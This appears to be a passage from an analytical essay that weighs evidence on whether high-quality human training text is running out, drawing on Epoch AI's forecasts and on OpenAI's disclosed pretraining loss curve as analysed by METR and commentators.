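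If 40 trillion tokens were the most anyone has used, and growth resumed today at the old rate, a training set would reach 400 trillion tokens in mid-2029. That is about a year later than the median forecast but well inside Epoch AI's interval of 2026 to 2032. However, the pause may reflect who publishes more than what is happening at the frontier. The American leaders keep their totals secret, and the Chinese developers that disclose theirs have less computing power.

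Those totals could be much larger. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers overtrain frontier models by up to a factor of 100 to save computation in reinforcement learning and everyday use. Epoch AI's formula gives 41 trillion tokens for a run of Grok 4's size without overtraining. Overtraining by a factor of 100 multiplies that by ten, to 410 trillion, the entire effective stock. If half of Grok 4's computation went into reinforcement learning, the figure falls to about 290 trillion, still close to the estimated stock of 2024.

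The "up to" matters here, because Epoch AI thought an overtraining factor of five more reasonable for the largest runs, which would put Grok 4 at 92 trillion tokens at most. The overtraining factor alone determines whether a closed developer exhausted the stock last year or has most of it left. Outsiders do not know that factor for any of the leading closed models, so they cannot say with confidence that the 2025 forecast of possible exhaustion before 2027 has failed.

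Patel and Han also give a reason to think the stock is larger than Epoch AI assumed. Strict filtering helps small models, which have little capacity to waste, but a large model may be able to learn from almost anything useful and ignore the rest. A developer that filters strictly also has to repeat the remaining data dozens of times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality. If they are right about large models, some of the text that Epoch AI's filters would remove is usable, and the stock will run out later than Epoch AI forecast.

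### Whether scarcity has slowed progress

A shortage of good text should show up first in pretraining, where models learn from it directly. Until November 2026, outsiders could only guess how pretraining was going inside the leading companies. That month, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed OpenAI's own record. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to use the measure in that record to set shared safety limits.

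The measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each next token in a text it had not seen. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed sample from its own codebase, so the scores reflect pretraining and exclude what reinforcement learning added.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws would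 have suggested a slowdown.

This is nearly the reverse of what a text shortage would lead us to expect. The slow years were 2022 to 2025, when the largest disclosed training sets held a small part of the effective stock. The fast stretch began in 2026, the year when good text would be gone according to the most repeated version of the forecast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the chart as long-awaited confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining never stopped working and had only become "boring" next to reinforcement learning.

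Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored barely better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Pretraining at OpenAI plateaued, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. People who talked about "peak data" in late 2024 would have expected a plateau of that length, so the record deserves a closer look before anyone uses it to dismiss them.

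In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) responds to METR's analysis with an explanation unrelated to data. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also built up computing power that its pretraining runs had not yet used. Fixing pretraining with that computing power available would produce a sharp bend in the curve around the time METR found one. gw is not certain that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

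The bend may also be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart does not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide real progress in the earlier period and make later progress look faster. Ord also suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

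The choice of text also matters. Generated data and automatic checks work best for code, which is a small part of what people write. A model could get much better at predicting OpenAI's code while getting no better at predicting letters or local newspapers. If models wrote some of that code, later models might predict it more easily simply because it resembles their training data.

Progress continued outside pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve in December and stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. So even if text was scarce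 between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI still improved its models through reinforcement learning on model-generated rollouts.

The remaining good argument for scarcity is that pretraining may have stalled because OpenAI ran short of useful human text, then recovered because its models became good enough to write what was missing. This would place Altman's "event horizon" in early 2026. The loss curve fits this explanation about as well as it fits gw's, since a lower loss is not evidence of whether people or models wrote the training data.

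At small scale, Patel and Han found that better datasets cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If frontier pretraining works the same way, a sudden improvement could well have come from better data. But the public datasets Patel and Han tested improved mainly through wider crawls and better filters. They did not investigate whether generated text can extend a dataset without harming the model, and they warn that pretraining progress will stall if it cannot.

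OpenAI could settle most of this by disclosing how many of the tokens in the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 training sets were written by people. If the human-written part stayed the same size while the total doubled, Altman's event horizon would look real. If both grew together, the stall had little to do with running out of text.
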